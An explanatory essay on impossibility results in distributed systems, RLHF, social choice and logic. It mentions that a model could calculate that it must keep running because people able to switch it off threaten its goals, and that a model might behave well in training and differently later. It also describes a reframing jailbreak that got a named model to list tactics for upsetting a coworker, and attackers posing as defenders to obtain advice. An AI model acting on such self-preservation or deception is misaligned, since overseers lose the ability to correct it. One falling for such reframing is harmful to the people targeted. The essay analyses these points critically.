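Google accepts very high measured availability instead of perfect availability, and it has spent heavily to prevent network partitions. If a partition happens anyway, some users have to wait, but nobody reads a wrong account balance, so this is a good substitution for most customers.

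Brewer's test for "effectively CA" was whether users write code to handle Spanner outages, and most did not. Google's engineers had already noticed the risk of this with Chubby, which failed so rarely that they might lose track of which programs depended on it. In 2009 they began shutting it down on purpose from time to time to prevent this.

### Promises that databases broke

A theorem can show that an advertised guarantee is impossible. If the guarantee is possible, someone still has to test whether a particular database provides it. Jepsen has tested more than two dozen databases, queues and similar services since 2013 by making machines and networks fail on purpose.

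JetStream, part of the messaging system NATS, promises to deliver every message at least once. Kingsbury (2025), in *NATS 2.12.1*, found that it could lose messages it had already acknowledged. A single operating-system crash was enough if it coincided with network delays or paused programs. Part of the reason was that JetStream wrote data to disk every two minutes by default, instead of before each acknowledgement as Paxos requires.

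Jepsen's *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2* (2026) reports lost transactions when machines crash in quick succession, and occasionally when crashes combine with partitions. Even without faults, the database allowed "lost updates", which its advertised level of protection rules out. For example, if two clerks each read a balance of 100, and one adds 10 while the other adds 20, the result may be 120 instead of 130. Jepsen recalls that in 2015 the system's makers claimed it provided a guarantee called snapshot isolation, although they had deliberately left out one of that guarantee's defining properties, and that money appeared or disappeared in a simulated bank.

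The CAP theorem doesn't rule out any of the promises in these cases. A database can write to disk before it acknowledges a message, though this makes it slower. Jepsen reported that Bufstream, another messaging system, lost acknowledged writes in healthy clusters, and that its makers had fixed this by version 0.1.3. So the test results are weak evidence that people ignore impossibility theorems. They are better evidence that an exact requirement is useful even when no theorem rules out meeting it, because a tester can catch a system violating it.

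### The RLHF trilemma

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 claim trade-offs for AI that resemble CAP. Despite Kleppmann's criticisms, Gilbert and Lynch's proof shows what such a claim needs. It defines each property, states what the network may do, and constructs, for any candidate system, a run in which that system fails. It also shows that the properties are compatible in pairs. For instance, a single central server is consistent and available as long as the network loses no messages, and a service that answers every read with the original value is available in any partition. Without such examples, one of the properties might be impossible on its own, in which case there would be no trade-off.

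Most large AI developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) claims that no RLHF system can be representative, tractable and robust at the same time.

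Under the paper's definitions, a system is representative if the reward model's estimate of its value is within ε of the average value that the whole population would give it. It is tractable if the data and computation it needs grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem. It is robust if the average value stays above some minimum with probability at least 1 − δ under a randomly drawn disturbance, such as a hostile prompt or a change in circumstances.

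According to Sahoo and colleagues, getting ε below 0.01 and δ below 0.001 for the world's population takes at least on the order of 2^*d* operations, where *d* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a context. They also say that developers collect 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons from annotators with similar backgrounds, and that true global representation would take 10 million to 100 million.

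According to the abstract, the paper contains a proof. The paper gives an "Informal Trilemma Statement", then discusses what a designer gives up by insisting on any two of the properties. Its own limitations section describes the cost arguments as "complexity sketches".

A model that refuses every request is a counterexample to the trilemma as stated. No disturbance changes what it does, so it is robust, provided the minimum is no higher than the average value people give to such a model. The reward model has to learn only that average. If people score the refusing model between 0 and 1, a random sample of fewer than 20,000 people is enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, however large the population. The useless model is therefore also representative and tractable. A theorem would need a condition that excludes it, just as the validity condition excludes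 generals who always retreat.

The definition of representativeness also fails to protect the minorities it is meant to protect. If nine people in ten value a model at 1 and the tenth values it at 0, the average is 0.9, and a reward model that outputs 0.9 counts as perfectly representative.

The formula for the required computation, κ · 2^*d* / (ε²*n*δ), has problems too. Elsewhere in the paper, *n* is the size of the population. With 50 dimensions, a million people and κ set to 1, the formula gives about 10^16 operations, the bottom of the paper's range of 10^16 to 10^51. With a billion people it gives 10^13, so the bound gets weaker as the population grows, although the paper argues that larger populations make the task harder. A single data-centre chip can do 10^16 operations in under a minute. The top of the range would be out of reach for any computer, but it depends on treating almost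 every combination of circumstances as a separate case. The definition of robustness does not require that, because it covers only randomly drawn disturbances.

RLHF may still represent people poorly. Sahoo and colleagues put the error of current systems at about 0.3, without having measured it, and say this leaves "vast room for improvement before hitting theoretical limits". If they are right, the trilemma would not be what limits developers today, even if it were true. They also advise each team to write down, before training, which requirement it is relaxing and why, and this advice does not depend on a theorem. For example, a team might aim at about 30 values drawn from human rights, or test against a hundred realistic scenarios instead of every conceivable one. Sahoo and colleagues also fear that developers will cite intractability as an excuse for biased systems, which is a good reason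 to be strict about what anyone has proved.

### A checklist and an empty set

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on testing language models, also present an "Alignment Trilemma". Its three criteria are whether a method improves the score it targets, whether that score measures what people care about, and whether the improvement survives new conditions and attacks. They call it an engineering checklist and state that it is not an impossibility result, and one method may improve all three. They cite CAP only as "historical inspiration" for the format. They also list observations that would count against their wider framework. The word "trilemma" still implies a stronger claim, and a reader who sees it in a citation could easily take it for a theorem.

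At the other extreme, *The Alignment Trap* (2025) concludes that a "safety-critical AI system", in the traditional engineering sense, is logically impossible, and that the set of such systems is "necessarily the empty set". Yet one of the ways forward it offers is to limit an AI system's power until people can feasibly verify that it is safe. If such a limited system still counts as AI, the set is not empty; otherwise, the conclusion covers a narrower class of systems than the word "AI" suggests. Claims about all AI often depend on an unstated restriction of this sort, and it is worth looking for one before checking any mathematics.

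### Advice that both sides can read

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, October 2026) contains a result with the form that the RLHF trilemma lacks. The paper begins with a familiar trick. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it declined. When they wrote instead that a coworker might be trying to upset them and asked what to watch for, it listed tactics, with examples. Anyone who wants to upset a coworker can ask the second question, but perhaps a clever enough AI could find advice that is useful only to people who ask honestly.

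The formal model of this conflict is a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker. Both players know the payoffs but have limited computing power. The AI has no such limit, but it cannot tell who is asking, so both players can read whatever it says.

A small example shows why this is a problem. A guard can watch only one of two doors. A burglar who picks an unwatched door steals 3 from the vault or 1 from the office, and he gets nothing at a watched door. The guard's best plan is to choose a door at random, watching the vault with probability 3/4, which limits the burglar to an average of 3/4 at either door. If the burglar learns this plan, he can see that both doors are worth using, so he looks for the mixture that makes the guard's average loss the same whichever door she watches. If he tries the vault with probability *q*, she loses an average of 1 − *q* when she watches the vault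 and 3*q* when she watches the office. These are equal when *q* is 1/4, which is his best plan.

With thousands of options, the hard part is working out which ones belong in the mixture. In almost every game, the defender's best plan shows which ones do, so the attacker only has to solve a set of linear equations. Mattsson and colleagues prove that finding a best plan from scratch is as hard as any problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. Solving linear equations belongs to a class of problems called DET, which theorists conjecture to be strictly easier.

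Their theorem assumes that the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, and every problem in DET. No AI can then meet all three of these requirements:

- In every game, it tells the defender enough to compute her best plan.
- In at least one game, it tells the attacker too little to compute his.
- Both players can read the same advice and have everything they need to interpret it.

The proof is that if the defender can work out her plan from public advice, the attacker can work it out too and use it to find his own. Any two of the requirements can be met together, as long as the attacker cannot solve all the games without help. Depending on the pair, the AI can send the plan privately to the defender, publish it for everyone, or say nothing.

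In the theorem, an AI is helpful only if it gives the best possible plan in every game, but it is harmless as long as the attacker falls short in at least one. Many developers would be content with an AI that helps fully with most conflicts and keeps quiet about the most dangerous kinds. The theorem does not apply to such an AI, because the AI does not meet the helpfulness requirement.

The theorem also defines harm as the attacker's ability to find his best plan, which differs from what people usually fear. A defender who follows her own best plan limits her average loss whatever the attacker does. The guard never loses more than 3/4 on average, even to a burglar who has read the same advice. His knowledge only takes away what she might have gained from his mistakes. The theorem doesn't cover third parties who never see the advice, and they may be the people a developer worries about most.

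Mattsson and colleagues study a second model in which the players lack information rather than computing power. In one game, two players search for a treasure in one of two places, and split it if both find it. Telling only the defender where it is raises her average share from 1/2 to 3/4, while telling both leaves it at 1/2. Another game has four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation lets the defender win outright in two of them and the attacker in the other two. Announcing the situation to both players every time doesn't help the defender, but announcing it to both only in the first two raises her average from 1/2 to 3/4. Public advice can therefore sometimes favour the defender, though the word "fundamental" in the title might lead a reader to doubt it.

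In games where the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, the mere presence of a helpful AI can even hurt the person it wants to help. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who doesn't know which she is prefers to launch a minor attack. A helpful AI will announce that she is strong whenever this is true, because that deters him. He then takes silence to mean that she is weak, and launches a major attack. In the paper's example, her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. She would be better off if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing.

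The paper considers which of its requirements a developer might drop. The AI could give deliberately imprecise advice, but this would also make it less useful to honest users, and competition discourages developers from doing it. Treating users differently is more promising. Developers already restrict some of their newest models to approved organisations at first. An AI could also ask a follow-up question that a real target could answer easily, such as what the coworker has said so far. Either method changes the assumptions behind the impossibility result, and relies on attackers being unable to pass for defenders with the time or money they are willing to spend. An attacker might invent a history, or behave well for weeks to earn valuable advice later, and if this works he gets everything the defender would have got.

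## Arrow's theorem, from voting to training on human feedback

Kenneth Arrow worked out his theorem as a graduate student and published it in a 1951 book. It concerns procedures that combine several people's rankings of alternatives into one group ranking. The alternatives can be candidates, laws, or possible answers from an AI model.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives Arrow's conditions in their standard modern form. In the list below, *x* ≻ᵢ *y* means that person *i* prefers *x* to *y*, and *x* ≻ *y* means that the group's ranking puts *x* above *y*.

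- Unrestricted domain: the procedure gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties. So if *x* ≻ *y* and *y* ≻ *z*, then *x* ≻ *z*.
- Unanimity, or the weak Pareto condition: if *x* ≻ᵢ *y* for every person *i*, then *x* ≻ *y*.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks *x* against *y* depends only on how each person ranks *x* against *y*, and not on anyone's opinion of *z*.
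- Non-dictatorship: there is no person *i* whose preference *x* ≻ᵢ *y* always produces *x* ≻ *y*, whatever the others prefer.

If there are at least three alternatives and a finite group of at least two people, no procedure meets all five conditions.

Majority voting, for example, fails the social ordering condition. Suppose one voter ranks three alternatives A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever alternative the group picks, two voters prefer the same other one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who published the paradox in 1785. Arrow showed that the problem is not limited to majority voting.

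### A short proof

Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, takes a procedure that meets the other four conditions and finds the dictator.

If every voter ranks B first or last, the group must also rank B first or last, even if the voters are evenly divided. Otherwise, the group would rank some alternative A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as some other alternative C. Now suppose every voter moves C above A. No voter's ranking of B against A or C changes, because B stays at one end of each ranking. By independence, the group still ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, so it ranks A at least as high as C. But every voter now prefers C to A, so the group's ranking violates unanimity.

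Next, every voter starts with B at the bottom, so the group ranks B at the bottom too. The voters then move B to the top of their rankings one at a time. Once they have all done so, the group must rank B at the top. The group can never rank B in between, so one voter's move takes B from the bottom of the group's ranking to the top. We'll call her Vera.

Suppose Vera now ranks A first, B second and C third. Those who moved before her keep B at the top, those who had yet to move keep it at the bottom, and all of them order A and C however they like. Everyone ranks A and B in the same order as just before Vera's move, when the group ranked B last, so the group puts A above B. Everyone ranks B and C in the same order as just after her move, when the group ranked B first, so the group puts B above C. The group therefore puts A above C, as Vera does, however the others rank them.

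Running the argument again with C in the role of B shows that someone decides between A and B. Vera's move alone changed how the group ranked those two, so she must be that person and is therefore a dictator.

### What each way out costs

In 1948 Duncan Black changed the model by restricting people's preferences. Suppose an office votes on its temperature, and each worker has a favourite setting and likes others less the further they are from it. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then never produces a cycle, and the median favourite wins. Everyone whose favourite is at or below the median prefers the median to any higher setting, and they are a majority. Likewise, a majority prefers the median to any lower setting.

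Condorcet's three voters do not fit this pattern, as Morreau (2014) invites readers to check in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. If three alternatives lie on a line, nobody ranks the middle one last, but each of A, B and C is the last choice of one of Condorcet's voters. Black's way out therefore assumes that opinion varies along one line. That is plausible for temperatures, but much less so for answers that differ in length, tone and politics at once.

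Another way around the theorem is to add information about how strongly people feel. Arrow left this out because he thought it meaningless to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring each person's strength of preference does not help unless it can be compared between people. If it can, the group can rank alternatives by total satisfaction.

John Harsanyi argued for such totals in 1955. His theorem, which Mongin (1994) restates, assumes that each person and an impartial observer choose consistently among gambles, and that the observer is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. The observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. The theorem does not supply the weights, so someone must still decide how much one person's strong preference counts against another's. It is also unclear what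 the utilities measure. They describe how a person gambles, and *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports the standard objection that they may have no connection to well-being. Sen made related criticisms, and Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer them with an argument that starts from options without risk.

People can also exaggerate their ratings to sway the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three people rate an answer from 0 to 10. Two give it 6 and the third thinks it deserves 3, so the average would be 5 if he reported honestly. By reporting 0, he can pull the average down to 4, closer to his own view. The median is 6 whether he reports 3 or 0, so using it removes his reason to exaggerate, but it also ignores how far below 6 his honest rating is.

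Most real voting rules give up independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a change of goal. Conitzer and colleagues call this the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow, and they illustrate the variety of rules it allows with 23 voters:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
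| 2 | C | B | A |

Three respectable voting rules elect three different winners from these ballots. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses the majorities between each pair of candidates. These form a cycle here, so the rule drops the narrowest one, A's over B, and B wins.

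Independence is meant to stop losing candidates from affecting the result. If A withdrew from this election, B would beat C under the Borda count by 13 votes to 10, even though nobody had changed their mind about B and C. Voters tolerate this when it is hard to tactically add or remove candidates.

The remaining way out is to randomize. A random dictatorship draws one voter by lot and adopts her ranking. Whoever is drawn, the result is a proper ranking that respects unanimity and independence, and before the draw nobody is the dictator. In 1977 Allan Gibbard proved that, with three or more alternatives and chance allowed, random dictatorships are the only rules that never reward voters for misreporting their rankings and never pick an alternative that everyone likes less than some other. The voters' chances of being drawn need not be equal.

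One drawback of a random dictatorship is that it never picks a compromise that everyone ranks second. Another is that if one annotator in a hundred prefers an answer that explains how to make a poison, a model that follows this rule gives that answer one time in a hundred.

Maximal lotteries use chance more sparingly. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the alternatives so that no other alternative, or mixture of alternatives, would beat it on average in a majority vote. If one alternative beats each of the others, it wins with certainty. In Condorcet's example, each alternative gets a probability of 1/3. For the 23 voters above, A wins with probability 3/11, B with 7/11, and C, the Borda winner, with only 1/11. By Gibbard's theorem, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under maximal lotteries.

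### Fitting a reward score is already a vote

In RLHF, a developer fits a reward model that gives each answer a score. Under the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, annotators should prefer answer *y* to answer *z* with probability 1/(1 + e^(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*))), where *r*(*y*) and *r*(*z*) are the answers' scores. The developer looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most likely. This makes sense if answers have one true quality that annotators perceive with some error. If annotators want different things, the fitting procedure still produces a single set of scores, which settles the disagreement without anyone choosing a voting rule.

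*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), explains that the rule is the Borda count when there are plenty of comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and each answer can have any score. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate against the others equals its actual average win rate. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted rate, so the scores rank answers by how often they win on average, as the Borda count does.

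*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the reply with the highest fitted score is not the majority's choice. Suppose a user asks for comments on a short story, and five annotators rank a gentle, a vague and a blunt reply from best to worst. Two rank them gentle, vague, blunt, and three rank them blunt, gentle, vague. The blunt reply beats each of the others by three votes to two, so its average win rate is 60 per cent. The gentle reply loses to the blunt one but beats the vague one unanimously, so its average is 70 per cent. The vague reply averages 20 per cent. The best-fitting scores put the gentle reply about 0.31 above the blunt one, and the blunt one about 1.24 above the vague one.

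| Preference | Annotators who have it | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle over vague | 100% | 82% |
| Blunt over vague | 60% | 78% |
| Gentle over blunt | 40% | 58% |

The last prediction is on the wrong side of 50 per cent, and further training magnifies the error. In the standard formula, training multiplies the original probability of an answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score and β is how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. If the gentle and blunt replies start out equally likely and β is 10, the gentle one ends up about 21 times as likely as the blunt one, and in the limit of unlimited β the model always gives the gentle one.

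This outcome isn't obviously wrong, since two of the five rank the blunt reply last and nobody ranks the gentle one last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majorities, and report the classic complaint that it therefore rewards blandness. The example shows that a choice was made, which a developer might have wanted to make deliberately.

Small technical decisions can change the voting rule. Many developers first reduce the annotators' judgments on each pair to a majority vote and treat the dissent as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting scores to these majority labels ranks the answers by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the example, taking the majority vote first is enough to change the winner to the blunt reply.

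Dropping independence is also a bigger problem here than in elections, because a language model generates the candidates and can easily produce the same answer in many wordings. Suppose the developer samples three paraphrases of the gentle reply, and annotators are as likely to prefer one version as another. Each gentle version now has an average win rate of 58 per cent, because it only ties with its copies. The blunt reply still has 60 per cent, so it wins. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, proved that standard fitting has this defect and that giving less weight to answers with close neighbours fixes it. Somebody still has to choose how to measure closeness.

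Arrow's theorem therefore does not show that RLHF is impossible. Standard fitting violates independence, as most voting rules do, but meets Arrow's other conditions in this idealized setting.

### A score that overrules everyone

A working reward model has to score answers no annotator has seen, so it must compute scores from features of the text rather than set each answer's score independently. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features and each annotator's own preferences have that form too. They proved that standard fitting can violate unanimity in this case.

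The following example adapts the construction in their proof. Six answers differ in two features:

| Answer | Jokes | Practical detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0 |

Seven in ten annotators like jokes, but value a unit of detail four times as much as a unit of jokes. They rank the answers in the order shown in the table. The other three in ten dislike jokes and don't care about detail. Everyone prefers answer 5 to answer 6, the majority because it has slightly more detail and the minority because it has fewer jokes. Yet the standard fit gives jokes a weight of about 0.53 and detail about 0.08, so answer 6 gets the higher score.

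In most of the comparisons, the answer with more jokes wins seven times out of ten. A weight on jokes accounts for nearly all of this pattern, so a weight on detail adds little. In the one comparison everybody agrees on, the two answers' features differ only slightly, so that comparison has almost no influence on the fit.

The example also violates a condition that Ge and colleagues call pairwise majority consistency. This condition requires that if the majority's preferences form a ranking, and some choice of weights produces it, the rule returns that ranking. Here seven people in ten submit the same ranking, but the fit returns a different one. The theorem covers every convex measure of error in common use, not just the Bradley–Terry one. Unlike the RLHF trilemma, it has exact definitions and a complete proof.

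Penalizing the score only when it contradicts a majority restores majority consistency but not unanimity. Ge and colleagues proved that when scores are weighted sums, no rule that uses only which side won each pairwise vote can guarantee unanimity. Their own rule, "leximax Copeland subject to PO" (PO stands for Pareto optimality, their name for unanimity), counts how many majority contests each answer wins. It then considers only the rankings that some choice of weights can produce and that contradict no unanimous preference. From the answers that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the most wins, then fills each later place the same way. At each step, a computer can quickly check which answers can come next by solving small systems of linear inequalities.

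This rule satisfies both conditions. It also ensures that an answer ranked first by a majority comes first, and that a winner never loses by gaining support. It fails another standard condition, separability, which requires that two groups of voters who separately produce the same ranking also produce it when combined.

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not aim to outperform existing methods. Their rule requires every majority and every unanimous preference among the answers as input, which developers could only estimate by sampling. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a more practical algorithm that handles incomplete preferences and cycles. On artificial and real data, the algorithm violated the two conditions less often than standard fitting did.

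Making the reward model more flexible may not solve the problem. Fitting respects unanimity when the scores are unconstrained, but Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the failure to richer classes of reward models. Nobody has established how often the failure happens in deployed systems. Developers could check by finding comparisons on which all their annotators agree and counting how many the reward model gets wrong.

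### Cycles, and answers drawn by lot

If majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can match them all, because scoring A above B and B above C puts A above C. Liu and colleagues proved this and also the converse, that if there are no ties and no Condorcet cycles, some set of scores agrees with every majority preference. Their result requires only that the preferred answer get the higher score, so it applies to any kind of reward model.

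In a simulation with three answers, about 6 per cent of the possible mixes of opinion produced a cycle. As the number of answers grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast, provided at least three annotators draw their rankings independently at random. This holds if all rankings are equally likely, and also if some answers are more popular than others by up to a fixed factor.

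Liu and colleagues conclude from this that a reward score cannot fully align a model with human preferences. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on what "fully" means. A single cycle anywhere among thousands of possible answers counts as a failure, even if it involves three poor answers that the model should never give. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats all of them, and a score could rank the fourth first. Real annotators also largely agree that a correct answer is better than gibberish, so their rankings are not random. The theorem is most relevant to questions with many comparably good answers, where people disagree because of taste or politics.

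One method for such cases does without scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that score-based models assume people's feedback contains no cycles, and that treating training as a game avoids this assumption. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced the best-known version. The developer trains a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Two language models compete, each trained to give answers that people would prefer to the other's. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither can do better by changing its behaviour. For a single question with a fixed list of answers and no other constraints, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

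Liu and colleagues showed that if one answer beats all the others, this method's equilibrium is to give it every time. Otherwise the model must randomize among at least three answers. Under their random-ranking assumptions, an answer that beats all the others becomes rare as the number of answers grows. With three annotators, quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves the chance that one exists.

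They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, but the mixing depends on cycles rather than on the size of the minority. The short-story example has no cycle, so the equilibrium is to give the blunt reply every time. Two annotators in five would always get the reply they like least, whereas standard fitting would give them their favourite.

The case for equilibrium methods is stronger for average satisfaction. Gölz and colleagues, whose results Halpern and colleagues summarize, suppose that each annotator privately assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1, and that η measures how reliably annotators choose the answer they value more. When η is large, the best possible average satisfaction is, in the worst case, about η/2 times what an equilibrium method achieves. No rule that uses one comparison per person can improve on that worst-case ratio. For standard fitting with unlimited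 further training, the worst-case ratio is at least about η and may be as high as the order of η².

Even the best rule loses so much because one comparison per annotator doesn't show how strongly each person feels. A population that barely cares can look the same as one evenly split into two passionate camps. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of opinions, under some conditions on its structure. Collecting more comparisons from each person may therefore help more than using a better rule.

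Finding an equilibrium between large language models is harder than raising a score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* trains the current model against a blend of itself and the original model, and tests this algorithm on summarizing text. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in a simple form of self-play and proposes a stabilized method, which it also tests on language models.

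### When principles disagree instead of people

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) thought that Arrow's theorem might not be a problem for AI systems, because some of Arrow's restrictions, such as the ban on comparing people's preferences, may not apply to them. Eckersley worried more about theorems in population ethics, which concerns choices that affect how many people exist and how well they live. In that field, a single person's moral views can conflict with each other.

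The simplest of these theorems comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. It starts with a million people who all have excellent lives, at a welfare level of 100. The first change raises them to 101 and adds an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living, at level 1. This seems no worse, since the original people gain and the new lives are worth living. The second change puts everyone at level 2. If the added group is large enough, someone who dislikes inequality should find this at least as good. The third change raises everyone to 3, which is clearly better. The result is a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Yet most people also believe that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, with lives like these. If the original million is such a population, the ranking is circular.

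A system that ranks all possible worlds must therefore violate at least one of these four principles. Eckersley argued that training on human judgments does not avoid this, because people's own judgments about such pairs contain the same conflict.

Eckersley avoids the impossibility by changing the goal from a complete ranking of worlds to an uncertain one. The system might leave some comparisons undecided, and Eckersley proved that it must then leave at least two undecided in any such circle. Or it might assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one principle, so the probabilities of violating each of the *n* principles in a circle add up to at least 1. At least one principle therefore has a probability of violation of at least 1/*n*, which is 1/4 for four principles.

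A system with an uncertain goal still has to decide what to do. It could do nothing, ask for human guidance or choose at random, though Eckersley conceded that none of these options is ideal. They are easier to accept for a tool that advises a hospital on allocating doctors' time than for a system that must decide in seconds.

Eckersley also hoped that uncertainty would make powerful AI safer, and offered two unproved conjectures. The first is that powerful agents with certain, open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that agents with uncertain goals will not, unless the others probably threaten "a wide range of objectives". That exception is large, because people who can switch a system off threaten nearly every objective it might have. A system that is unsure which of several goals is right could still calculate that it needs to keep running to pursue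 any of them. Whether uncertainty helps depends on what the system is uncertain about and whether it treats people as a source of information about the answer.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites these theorems in discussing whether people can control AI, but the theorems concern which moral rankings are consistent. People with inconsistent moral views could still completely control a machine.

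### Choosing a voting rule on purpose

Conitzer and colleagues are more optimistic about what social choice theory can offer. They acknowledge that naive ways of combining preferences can produce cycles and contradictions, but argue that the field also supplies the tools to prevent them. Sen had long promoted such a "possibilist" reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

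The main proposal is to make the voting step explicit. A jury, rather than one annotator, could rank a set of answers. The developer would then combine the rankings using a stated rule and train the reward model on the result. Alternatively, the developer could train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then simulate a vote among a representative sample of the affected population. This simulated vote could even run each time a user asks a question. A rule that picks several winners would let the system list the main views on a controversial issue. Where disagreement is too deep, different groups might have different AI systems, although these could conflict with one another.

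This position paper, which grew out of a workshop in Berkeley, does not test these proposals. It also warns that every reasonable voting rule will sometimes tempt people to misreport their preferences. Still, it answers the claim that Arrow's theorem makes collective alignment hopeless. Developers should expect any rule to have drawbacks, but they have many to choose from and can pick the one whose failures matter least for the task. For a chatbot, Conitzer and colleagues suggest that resistance to near-duplicate answers may be especially important, and the Borda count, which standard RLHF approximates, is bad at this.

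### Whether aggregation was the safety problem

Suppose one person supplied every comparison and was the only person the system would ever affect. There would be no majority cycles, and dictatorship would be the right voting rule. But the model might still have learned to write answers that look good to that person instead of answers that are good, or it might behave well in training and differently later. The person's choices might also be a poor guide to their values. None of these problems comes from combining preferences, so no voting rule removes them.

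The same gap remains with many annotators and a perfect aggregation rule, because a reward score affects a model only through training, and that training need not make the score the model's goal. Halpern and colleagues make a milder version of this point, that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not produce a language model that has them. For example, further training can concentrate the language model's output on a few high-scoring answers, even if the reward model scores many others almost as high.

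Some aggregation failures do affect safety directly. If every annotator prefers a refusal to a set of instructions for making a weapon, but the reward model ranks the instructions higher, the developer has trained the system towards something nobody wanted. Ge and colleagues' theorem shows that standard fitting does not rule this out, so in high-stakes cases it is worth checking that the reward model preserves unanimous preferences.

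Another of Arrow's conditions, unrestricted domain, works against safety. It requires the procedure to accept any preferences people have, including a wish to hurt others. If most annotators wanted the system to help them persecute a minority, a rule could satisfy majority consistency and unanimity and still recommend helping them. Developers have good reason to violate this condition deliberately by refusing to count such preferences.

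## Gödel's and Löb's theorems and systems that reason about themselves

An AI system that rewrites its own program needs a reason to rely on the new version. If that reason must be a proof, the system soon has to prove things about its own methods of proof. Logicians had trouble with such proofs before computers existed.

In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert asked for a formal system for all of mathematics, with axioms and rules so exact that checking a proof would be mechanical. He expected the system to be complete, meaning it would prove or refute every statement in its language. He also wanted a proof that it was consistent, meaning it would never prove both a statement and its negation. To avoid circularity, that proof had to use only "finitary" reasoning, the elementary and undoubted arguments about finite strings of symbols.

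### Gödel's two theorems

In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems that ended this plan in its original form. They apply to any consistent formal system F that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer program could list. The first theorem requires only basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers. The second also requires some mathematical induction, which is part of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

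- First theorem: there is a statement in F's language that F neither proves nor refutes.
- Second theorem: F does not prove Con(F), the arithmetical statement that no proof in F ends in a contradiction.

Gödel numbered F's statements and proofs, so that "F proves statement number *k*" became a claim about whole numbers. He then constructed a statement G that is equivalent to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, F could prove by calculation that this proof exists. It would then have proved both G and the negation of G, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G, which makes G true. Gödel assumed slightly more than consistency to show that F does not refute G either. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different statement that F can neither prove nor refute as long as F is consistent.

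The second theorem follows because F can carry out most of this argument itself. It can prove "if F is consistent, then F does not prove G". If it could also prove Con(F), it would prove G.

All the conditions matter. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a complete set of axioms, and Alfred Tarski showed that the real numbers do too. Taking every true statement about whole numbers as an axiom would also give a complete system, but no program could list the axioms.

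Most logicians think that all finitary reasoning fits inside Peano arithmetic. If they are right, finitary reasoning cannot prove the consistency of Peano arithmetic, let alone of set theory. Still, a proof of Con(F) in F would not reassure anyone who doubted F, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

### How mathematics carried on

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using finitary steps and one principle about countdowns that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. In a simple example of a countdown, you start with a pair of numbers such as (2, 5). At each step, you must either lower the second number, or lower the first and replace the second with any number you like. You might go from (2, 5) to (2, 0) and then to (1, 1,000,000). Every such countdown ends, although nobody can say in advance how long it will take.

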